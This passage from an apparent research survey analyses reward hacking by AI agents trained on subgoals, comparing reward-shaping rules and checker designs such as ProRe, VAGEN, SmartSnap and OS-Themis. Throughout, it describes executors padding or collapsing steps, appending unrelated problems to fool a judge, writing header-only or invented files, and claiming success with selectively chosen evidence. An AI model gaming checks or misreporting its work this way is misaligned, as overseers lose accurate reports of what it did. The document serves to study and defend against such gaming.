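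The same thing happens in a run of any length. Over T steps, the discounted payments add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_(T−1) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last is added when the executor enters a state and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the executor can't change the state it started in. The average reward of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. This works even if Φ is inaccurate. If a judge wrongly rates a header-only file as 60% of the task, the reward for writing the file and the later deduction rise equally.

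The shaping rewards cancel only if Φ depends on the state alone, because training has to subtract the same amount when the executor leaves a state as it added when the executor entered it. An ordinary bonus for creating report.csv is never subtracted, so an executor could create the file, delete it and create it again to collect the bonus twice. Under shaping, deleting the file would subtract the reward that creating it had added. Φ also has to be zero at the end of a run. If a run could stop while Φ was still 0.6, the executor would keep the 0.6, and gaming the check would again bring more reward than doing the work.

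The final reward has to be correct as well. Shaping preserves the task reward's ranking of policies, even if that ranking is wrong. If the check that accepted DeepSeek-R1-Zero's empty model file in Thaman's benchmark had been the final check, that submission would still have earned as much reward as an honest one under shaping.

### A language model's score as the potential

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose using a language model to supply Φ. The model reads a description of the state and rates how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal, from 0 to 1. They contrast this with having a language model write the reward function itself, which can change which policy is best if the function is bad.

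So far, only a proof and a small numerical check support the proposal. The check used a problem with three states and tried four potentials, one of them 10 to 20 times as large as the real reward, and the best policy was the same every time. It also showed that a nonzero potential at the end changes the policy's value. With Φ equal to 1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, the best policy's value fell from 0.90 to 0.71, because shaping subtracted 1 at the start and returned only 0.9² = 0.81 at the end.

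Hounwanou and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid game with a key and a locked door. They switched the shaping off because two model calls per step would have taken weeks on their hardware. This was a pilot, and the full experiments are still to come. The completion check never passed a subgoal because it looked for phrases such as "pick up", while the planner wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again". The agents therefore stayed on the first subgoal for whole episodes.

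There is also a gap between the proof and the published formula. The formula scores both states against the old subgoal g:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

When the agent moves on to a new subgoal, the terms don't cancel, because the next step subtracts the state's score for the new subgoal, which may be much lower than its score for the old one. In the invoice task with γ = 1, suppose a finished export scores 0.3 and the totals, not yet started, score 0. Even if Φ is zero at the end, the executor keeps 0.3 for getting past the first check. The gamed run therefore earns 0.3, more than the honest run's average of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.25. Scoring s′ against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation, provided that Φ also counts the subgoals already passed, so that it doesn't drop whenever one is finished. The three-state check couldn't have exposed the problem because it involved no change of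 subgoal.

Even with the right formula, shaping guarantees only that the best policy stays the best, and training may never find that policy. A misleading Φ can steer the executor away from useful actions for a long time. Shaping may also have no effect under ordinary GRPO, which credits whole runs. If γ is 1 and all the attempts start in the same state, shaping adds the same number to every run's total, and GRPO removes that number when it subtracts the group's mean. Shaping can help only methods that credit individual steps, such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which Hounwanou and colleagues used.

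### When the executor chooses the number of steps

Even if every step is judged correctly, an executor may be able to game the reward by changing the number of steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and saw it do this both by writing more steps and by writing fewer. A second model judged each step of the solution and then the solution as a whole.

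One rule combined the two verdicts. If the judge marked k of n steps as correct, the reward was

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y,

where y is 1 if the judge accepted the solution and 0 if not. Take a failed solution with four steps, one of them wrong. Its steps earn 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model splits each correct step into three, nine of ten steps are correct and they earn 0.36, though the answer is no better. The model did learn to split its work. In one example, a problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, with simple additions spread over several steps. The training reward rose steadily, but this rule gave the lowest test accuracy of the four that the researchers compared.

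Another rule had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step in a K-step solution a reward of 1/K, so a fully correct solution received 1 in total, however long it was. But training then compared each step's reward with the average across all the steps in the group. Suppose a group has two correct solutions, one with a single step and one with ten. The average reward over the eleven steps is 2/11, or about 0.18. The single step's reward of 1 is far above that average, while each of the ten steps receives 0.1, which is below it. With no penalty to prevent it, the model put whole solutions into one step.

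The reward that used only the judge's final verdict avoided both problems and reached 41.1% average test accuracy on three benchmarks, within a tenth of a point of the 1/K rule. The best rule, which reached 44.0%, also started from the final verdict but ignored correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this rule produced even longer solutions, because the judge found few errors in long texts.

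Basing the reward on a final verdict did not prevent cheating when the judge could be fooled about the whole solution. In runs without strict format rules, the model appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge graded that problem instead of the original. The training reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

These were single written solutions, so we can only infer that executors would do the same with subgoals. A model that both writes the plan and carries it out certainly has the opportunity. It could list "open the database", "write the query" and "run the query" as three subgoals, or call the whole invoice task one subgoal, depending on which earned more reward. Plans can be bloated even without that incentive. The planner in Hounwanou and colleagues' study wrote an average of eight subgoals per task, while human plans had about 3.6.

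### What four recent systems pay for

Four recent training systems handle these problems differently. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that uses search tools to decide which of two long answers is better. The other three train executors. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate phone apps, *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains assistants that call tools during a conversation, and *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in text-based household and science simulations. The systems differ most in what reward a failed run can still receive.

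| System | Payment for steps in a successful run | Payment for steps in a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Up to 0.5 for choosing the right tools | None |
| Zheng and colleagues | A payment at each milestone | The share of milestones reached, at every step, plus a payment at each milestone |
| Zhang and colleagues | The weight of each checklist item passed | The same, since there is no separate reward for success |
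| Diao and colleagues | None, only penalties | None, only penalties |

**Credit behind a gate.** The reward for Hu and colleagues' judge is

R = E + [E > 0] × 0.5 × T,

where E is 1 if the model picks the better answer, T is 1 if it chose suitable tools, and the bracket is 1 only when E is positive. A wrong judgment earns nothing, however good the searches were. The researchers tested this gate by removing it, and the model began to search excessively, both in training and afterwards. When they removed the payment for tools altogether, it went the other way, searching less and making more mistakes.

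This is the most direct evidence here that a gate reduces gaming, but the gate may not have been the only difference. The ungated reward ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, which suggests that it also penalised unsuitable tools. The gate is also unusually easy to pass, because a model choosing between two answers can guess correctly half the time. Training therefore seldom runs out of signal, but a pointless search before a lucky guess still earns the reward. Each search is also only a step towards a judgment, not a planned subgoal with its own completion check.

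**Milestones.** ADMIRE, a system by Zheng and colleagues, rewards progress in failed runs, which the gate rules out. A language model reads a successful run and lists its key events, such as "Search button clicked", and revises the list when the agent finds a better route. A program then compares the description of each action with the next milestone on the list and counts a match if the two texts are similar enough. The agent has to reach the milestones in order. If it reaches k of K milestones and fails, every step gets a reward of k/K, and the steps that matched a milestone get a bonus.

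Zheng and colleagues argue that milestones taken from real successes are harder to game than a model's judgment of each step. Because the milestones and their order are fixed, the agent can't earn extra reward by inventing steps. But the program compares descriptions of actions and doesn't inspect the phone, so a tap on "Save" could match a milestone even if the app saved nothing. The main experiments measured success rates, not false matches. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 32.8% to 44.0%, compared with 39.7% when training rewarded only the outcome.

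Whether a false match would be worth pursuing depends on the weight w that training gives to milestones. This calculation uses the success rates from the invoice example and ignores the bonuses at individual steps. A failed run that hits every milestone earns w per step. An honest run averages 0.1 + 0.4w, because it succeeds 10% of the time and fails after reaching every milestone another 40% of the time. Gaming therefore earns more reward if w is above about 0.17. The obvious remedy is to remove the k/K credit for failed runs, which is the easiest part of the reward to game, but doing so hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tried.

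**Checklists.** In CM2, GPT-5 reads a recorded conversation and writes a list of yes-or-no items for each turn. One item checks whether the assistant offered cheaper options when a van cost more than the user's $500 target. Each turn's item weights add up to 1, and some items depend on others. A judge reads the conversation after each step, and the executor earns reward for an item when it changes from unmet to met, if its prerequisites were already met. The executor doesn't write the list, so it can't earn more by splitting its work into more items, and repeating a finished item earns nothing unless the judge has since marked it unmet. If the executor fails an item marked as strict, the run stops at the end of that turn.

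These rules limit the reward for a false pass but don't eliminate it. The final result earns no reward, so a run that fools the judge on every item gets full marks. Stopping a run early may also create a loophole, because a run's reward is averaged over its turns. If the average for a stopped run counts only the turns it reached, a run stopped after failing a single item worth 0.2 in its first turn scores 0.8, while one that continues for four turns and earns 0.7 in each scores 0.7.

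Zhang and colleagues compared ways of assigning the rewards, but didn't set out to measure gaming. Crediting individual steps made the agent learn faster at first, but then training collapsed. Crediting the whole run was slower and more stable. They attribute the collapse to noise in the judge's verdicts. That is more plausible than gaming, because the checklist reward fell during the collapse, and an agent that had learned to fool the checklist would have kept it high. The final agent scored 26.8% on tau2-bench, which was not part of its training data, compared with 18.4% for a model trained to imitate the same conversations, so at least some of the reward went to real improvement.

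Diao and colleagues give HIPIF's executor no bonus for finishing a subgoal. The executor writes its own subgoals and decides when it has finished them, so with a bonus for each one, it could write easy subgoals and declare them done. Instead, every step receives the final task reward, minus penalties when the executor names an object that isn't there, repeats an action that gets the same response, or breaks the output format. In successful runs, HIPIF also penalises subgoals that ended with a failed action.

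They chose rule-based penalties partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking. This reasoning holds up to a point, because a false claim of completion receives no reward, but it receives no direct penalty either. The agent can also avoid the repetition penalty by varying its useless actions, and the rules in *Lean4AgenticRL* have the same weakness. When every attempt in a group fails, the steps without penalties score above average, so training reinforces them whether or not they made any progress.

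### The cost of waiting for success

Rules that withhold credit until the task succeeds work only if some attempts succeed. If an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of containing no successes. At a success rate of 1%, that chance rises to 92%. The executor learns nothing from such a group, even if some attempts exported every invoice correctly and went wrong only in the last step.

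ADMIRE's results on difficult phone tasks also favor training with milestones over training on outcomes alone. The 7-billion-parameter agent completed 14.3% of the hardest tasks before training, 9.5% after training on outcomes alone, and 19.0% after training with milestones. But these percentages match 3, 2 and 4 successes out of 21 tasks, so chance could easily explain the differences.

The limit s/(1 − q) allows a small bonus for each subgoal, but under GRPO a small bonus can reinforce gaming as strongly as a large one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so multiplying all of them by the same number doesn't change the advantages. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and seven earn nothing while one earns 0.02 for a gamed export. That attempt's advantage is about 2.5, the same as if the export had earned 1. Keeping the bonus small helps protect against gaming only in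 groups where some attempt completes the task, or if training doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Whether to reward subgoals in failed runs depends on how often the executor already completes the task. If it completes a third of its invoice runs, only about 4% of groups of eight runs contain no success, so the developer loses little by rewarding subgoals only in successful runs. If it almost never completes the task, it will probably need some reward for partial progress. The developer should then set the list of subgoals in advance, reward each only once, and audit the passes in failed runs, because the final result can't correct a false pass there.

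## Which checker designs make gaming rarer, and at what cost?

Changing the reward rule doesn't reduce the checker's mistakes. The best-tested way to reduce them is to give the checker better evidence, usually by letting it inspect the environment instead of only reading a record of the run. Researchers have measured the accuracy of these designs on whole tasks, with executors that had not trained against them. Applying the figures to subgoals is therefore an inference, and an executor trained against these checkers might find weaknesses that the figures don't show.

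### Checkers that look for themselves

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a checker for agents that operate phone apps. A general language model (the reasoner) reads the task and writes a smaller task that would reveal whether the agent being checked (the executor) succeeded. After the executor stops, a second agent carries out this probing task. For example, if the executor had to take two photos, the second agent opens the gallery and looks for two new ones. The second agent then summarizes the executor's run and its own findings as short claims, and the reasoner decides whether the claims agree.

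The design depends on work being easier to check than to do. On three benchmarks, the same agent completed 64% to 67% of the probing tasks but only 28% to 54% of the original ones, and a probe took about 6 steps, compared with 12 to 15 for an original task. About a third of the probes still failed, and a failed probe can look just like missing work.

This is probably why simple probing made the checker stricter as well as better informed. The published percentages match 116 runs, of which 55 had failed. Without probing, the judge passed 9 of the failed runs and rejected 4 of the successful ones. When it probed with tasks written from a simple template, it passed only 3 failed runs but rejected 9 successful ones. The full system, which plans its probes, compares claims and probes again if necessary, passed 3 failed runs and rejected 3 successful ones. It therefore cut the false-positive rate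 from 16% to about 5% without rejecting more successful runs, but it made only seven fewer errors in total than the judge without probing.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, a later verifier that probes only when needed. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the executor's actions. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it opens earlier screenshots, and it runs commands or operates the computer itself only if those aren't enough either. The summary leaves out the executor's plans, which protects the verifier from some persuasive reasoning. But it keeps the executor's descriptions of what was on the screen, so an invented observation could still mislead the verifier.

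Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other checkers on 361 desktop tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the checkers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people corrected the benchmark's verdicts. The false-pass rates below are approximate because they are derived from the published precision, recall and success rates.

| What the checker uses | Failed runs it passes | Successful runs it rejects |
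|---|---|---|
| The last screenshot | 23% | 27% |
| The last screenshot and all actions, with every subgoal required | 12% | 23% |
| The last 15 screenshots and all actions | 24% | 11% |
| The run and a set of probes (ProRe) | 19% | 9% |
| The run, with probes if needed (VAGEN) | 12% | 5% |

VAGEN passed half as many failed runs as the judge that read 15 screenshots. A judge that never interacted with the environment passed equally few by splitting the task into subgoals and requiring all of them, but it also rejected nearly a quarter of the successful runs. On these tasks, looking at the live environment seems to have helped mainly by letting a strict checker recognise success.

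ProRe did worse in Cui and colleagues' tests than in its own. They think this is because its reasoner writes the probing tasks without access to the run or the environment, so those tasks can involve things that don't exist. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because Cui and colleagues ran ProRe, a rival to their own system, on desktop tasks instead of phone tasks and with different models.

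VAGEN and ProRe don't need a person to write a test for each task, but probing the environment takes many steps. VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to check a desktop task that the executor had taken 28.5 steps to attempt. It used about 12 screenshots and generated about 1,200 tokens per task, while ProRe took 25.2 steps, used 24 screenshots and generated about 1,900 tokens. Dai and colleagues put ProRe's cost at about $0.06 per phone task. When Cui and colleagues removed VAGEN's tools for interacting with the environment, it needed only 6.4 steps, but its agreement with the benchmark's verdicts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

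Cui and colleagues also used the checkers as training rewards. A 7-billion-parameter agent solved 22.4% of the desktop tasks before training, 34.3% after training with VAGEN, and 30.5% after training with ProRe, the weaker checker. The comparison covers success rates but not false passes during training, so it doesn't show whether either agent learned to fool its checker.

Checking subgoals this way would be easier in one respect than checking after the task, when someone may have shut the environment down. But the executor has to keep working in the same environment, so a verifier that closes a file or leaves the wrong page open can break the next step. VAGEN has a read-only mode for repeated checks, which uses instructions and a second language model to keep the verifier from changing important evidence. Cui and colleagues still recommend running it in a sandbox with limited permissions.

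Probing every subgoal would also make runs much longer. The desktop tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* have about nine subgoals each. If a probe takes 6 steps, as on the phones, checking all nine adds 54 steps to a run of about 28. A developer would probably want to probe only the subgoals that later work depends on most, such as the invoice export.

In the invoice task, a live checker that opens report.csv will catch a file with only a header, but it will pass 412 invented rows unless it also queries the database. It also inspects the environment only at the time of the check, so it could pass the temporary repairs in *Incident-Arena*.

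### Executors that choose their own evidence

Another way to get better evidence is to make the executor find it. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained phone agents both to complete a task and to prove that they had done so. At the end, the agent submits a closing message and a list of step numbers. For each listed step, a program copies the recorded action and what the phone displayed next. The judge sees these records, the task and the message, but not the rest of the run.

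Judging the agent by exhibits from its record is safer than accepting its own account, because the agent can't rewrite an exhibit. If the record contains no good proof, the agent can take extra steps to create some. After installing a browser extension, for example, it might open the toolbar to show the new icon. The judge has to treat anything that isn't in the exhibits as not having happened.

But the agent can still choose what to leave out. Suppose an executor exports the invoices, sees "412 rows written", and then gets an error that empties the file. It could submit the step that shows the message and omit the one that shows the error. An executor with a command line could also print "412 rows written" without exporting anything and submit the output as an exhibit, since the record of that command would be genuine. The agents in the experiment could only tap, type and swipe, so it was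 harder for them to fake a message this way.

The reward doesn't discourage a false claim either. An agent earns 0.2 for relevant evidence, even if the evidence shows that it failed, and another 0.8 if the judge accepts that it succeeded. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a false claim. An agent that has failed and submits relevant evidence then gets

0.2 if it admits the failure, and 0.2 + 0.8a if it claims success.

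Claiming success has a higher expected reward than reporting honestly whenever a is above zero. If a rejected claim carried a penalty c, honesty would have the higher expected reward when (1 − a)c > 0.8a. With a = 0.1, a penalty of about 0.09 would be enough.

Cai and colleagues guard against the judge's errors by asking it three times and requiring two passes. This helps with rare errors. If the three answers were independent, voting would reduce the pass rate of a false claim from 20% to about 10%. But it would raise the success rate of a trick from 70% to 78%, so voting strengthens the exploits that a policy is most likely to keep. In practice, three answers from one model about the same evidence are unlikely to be independent, which makes both effects smaller.

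Each exhibit also carries a small penalty, partly to stop agents from giving the judge too much material. The agents eventually submitted about 1.5 exhibits on average. One of them, built on Llama 3.1, ended up submitting only its last screenshot, which involves little deliberate selection of evidence.

On 138 phone tasks, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 10.1% to 26.8% after fine-tuning on examples with evidence, and then to 36.2% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on an existing set of examples without evidence raised it to only 19.6%. Both sets covered the same training tasks, but different models wrote the examples with evidence, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference. For Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised the success rate only from 30.2% to 30.4%.

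A different language model scored these results by reading whole runs, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to pass the checks of the judge they trained with, though the two models could share a weakness. The experiments measured task success, not how often the judge accepted false claims or rejected true ones, so they can't establish that choosing evidence reduces gaming. They also don't show how much compute it takes to check a run, although reading one or two exhibits should take much less than reading every screen.

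### Milestones and a second look

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking of phone, desktop and web agents among four roles. A selector, a separate model that chooses the evidence, reads the finished run, picks the steps on which success depends, called milestones, and writes down what each should have changed. A verifier compares the screenshots from before and after each milestone and passes or fails it. A reviewer then looks for unchecked requirements and can send the selector back for more milestones. Finally, a judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether the task succeeded.

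They tested versions that each lacked one role on 1,409 runs, about half of them successful, using Qwen3-VL-235B for every remaining role. The false-pass rates are again calculated from the published figures.

| Version | Failed runs it passes | Successful runs it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| All four roles | 6% | 18% |
| No reviewer | 15% | 12% |
| No selector, so the verifier checks every step | 22% | 11% |
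| No verifier, so every milestone counts as achieved | 26% | 10% |
| No judge, so every milestone has to pass | 1% | 95% |

The last row, which requires every milestone to pass, matters most for subgoal systems because many of them use this rule. It almost eliminated false passes, but it also rejected 95% of the successful runs. With about seven milestones per run, that would happen if each one independently passed about 65% of the time. Li and colleagues explain that an agent can get an intermediate step wrong and still complete the task. Each milestone is tied to a particular step, so an agent that taps the wrong button and then corrects itself still fails that milestone. A subgoal check should reject fewer successful runs if it tests the resulting state and lets the executor try again.

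The quantity J from Gupta and Joshi's review is the acceptance rate for correct work minus the acceptance rate for incorrect work. Adding the reviewer raises J only from about 0.74 to 0.76, because rejecting more correct work offsets most of the gain from fewer false passes. If the errors were random, this change would barely affect training. The reviewer helps more on hard tasks, where failed attempts greatly outnumber successful ones. If an executor succeeds 10% of the time, about 59% of the runs that pass with the reviewer are real successes, compared with about 40% without it. The test didn't address whether the reviewer also removes the particular errors that an executor would learn to exploit.

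In one example, the reviewer caught errors that the verifier had missed. An agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note, but it typed "Hello, world!" and stopped without saving the file. The verifier passed all four milestones. The selector had written its milestone after reading the run and had copied the agent's spelling into the requirement, so the verifier correctly matched the screen to a wrong criterion. The judge would have passed the task, but it changed its verdict after the reviewer pointed out the lower-case letter, the unsaved file and the cursor position.

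Checking a run took an average of 14.1 model calls, about 165,000 input tokens and 118 seconds. That is slow if the check has to finish before the next subgoal can start. It mattered little in training, because collecting a batch of runs took about 57 minutes and the checks ran at the same time.

As a training reward, OS-Themis raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate on AndroidWorld from 47.6% to 54.7%. A simpler judge that used the same large model but saw only the last two screenshots raised it to 51.7%. OS-Themis still raised it to 53.4% when an 8-billion-parameter model filled all four of its roles, so a developer may get most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

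OS-Themis did badly on another collection of web runs, rejecting 46% of the successful ones. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to runs that recorded actions without any reasoning. If that is right, it relies on the executor's explanations, which *Gaming the Judge* rewrote to mislead other judges.

### Fixing the check before the work starts

A check written before the work begins can't be based on what the executor did. In VeriMAP, a system that plans work for several agents, the planner writes each subtask together with a function to verify it. Unlike the generator in Anthropic's sprint contracts, this planner doesn't carry out the work, so it has less incentive to leave out a difficult test, although it can still omit one by mistake.

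Goal-Autopilot adds a rule about stopping. An agent may not end with "done" unless its gate, the program that tests the goal, has run and passed. The guarantee is a short piece of logic. Call a gate sound if it passes only when the goal holds. Then:

1. If the agent ends with "done", the gate has passed.
2. If the gate has passed, the goal holds.
3. So if the agent ends with "done", the goal holds.

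The stopping rule lets an executor say "done" only after it passes the gate. This rules out success reports made without any test, such as the false success flags in AppWorld. But passing the gate shows that the work was done only if the gate is sound, and a gate that can be gamed is not. An executor that passes a weak gate with a header-only file can say "done" without breaking the rule.

A gate can even raise the number of false passes if the executor keeps trying until it gets through. Dai and colleagues work out the effect of retrying against an imperfect checker. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and a the checker's accuracy, which they assume is the same for good and bad attempts. With enough retries, the chance that the accepted attempt is correct approaches

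pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

If a checker is right 94% of the time and half of all attempts succeed, 94% of the attempts it accepts are correct. If only one in ten succeeds, the figure falls to 64%, so more than a third of the subgoals the checker accepts are unfinished. This calculation treats the attempts as independent. The figure may be even lower if the executor learns from each rejection what the checker accepts.

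Tests fixed in advance also reject good work that their writers did not foresee. Cui and colleagues compared the checkers on 361 desktop tasks that had human-written test scripts. When two researchers reviewed the results from Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found no false passes among the roughly 200 runs the scripts had accepted. But they agreed that 34 of the rejected runs had succeeded, so the scripts had rejected about 14% of all successful runs. One agent had changed a browser's language from the command line instead of through the menus. Another had named a photograph "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the list of accepted names.

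By this measure, the scripts prevented false passes far better than any of the language-model checkers, though nobody had trained the agent to exploit them. People have to write these scripts, and each benchmark needs one for every task. Dai and colleagues count more than 116 hand-built tests in AndroidWorld and more than 150 in WindowsAgentArena, but don't say how long they took to write. A planner that writes its own verification functions saves that labour, but its tests may be less strict and less fair.

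### Attacking the checker first

A developer can look for loopholes in a check by telling an agent to pass it without doing the work, and then fix whatever the agent exploits. An audit from October 2026 found that 409 of 1,860 command-line tasks, or 22%, were hackable. If each check in a ten-step plan independently had a 22% chance of being hackable, the chance that all ten were secure would be about 8%.

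Repairs can greatly reduce gaming without making the task harder for honest agents, as Thaman's four changes to the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* showed. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a checker is secure, because it doesn't test tricks the attacking agent never thought of. Blocking one exploit may also make room for another, as Lyu and colleagues found. It makes sense to repeat the attack after each repair, preferably with the executor that is about to be trained, since the checker's exposure depends on what that executor tends to try.

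Some of these loopholes exist because the executor can access the checker's files, and moving the checker to a separate machine closes them. This doesn't help when the checker relies on evidence the executor supplies, such as a file of invented rows.

Live checkers have the opposite problem. VAGEN runs its commands on the computer the executor has just used, so it depends on programs and files the executor could have changed. For the invoice export, a developer could combine the two approaches by having a separate machine copy report.csv and compare it with the database, using a login the executor doesn't have. This protects the comparison only if the executor also can't write to the database.

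### Telling the executor not to cheat

Instructions are the easiest measure to implement, because they add only a few lines to the prompt and don't change the checker. The checker therefore rejects no more honest work than before, but it can still accept a false result.

Warnings against cheating vary too much in their effect to rely on. In the benchmark BAITBENCH, telling agents not to exploit shortcuts made a difference of only about 6 percentage points (60.2% against 54.0%). The general warning in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol but increased it by Gemini 3.1 Pro. That benchmark's rates are lower bounds on cheating, because it records only whether an agent opened the planted files and misses any other kind of cheating.

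Specific instructions seem to work best when the agent also has a legitimate alternative, like the reporting tool in Matter's experiments. A subgoal system could similarly let the executor mark a step as "blocked" and return it to the planner. The planner would need to check those reports too, since an executor could use them to avoid a step that was merely difficult.
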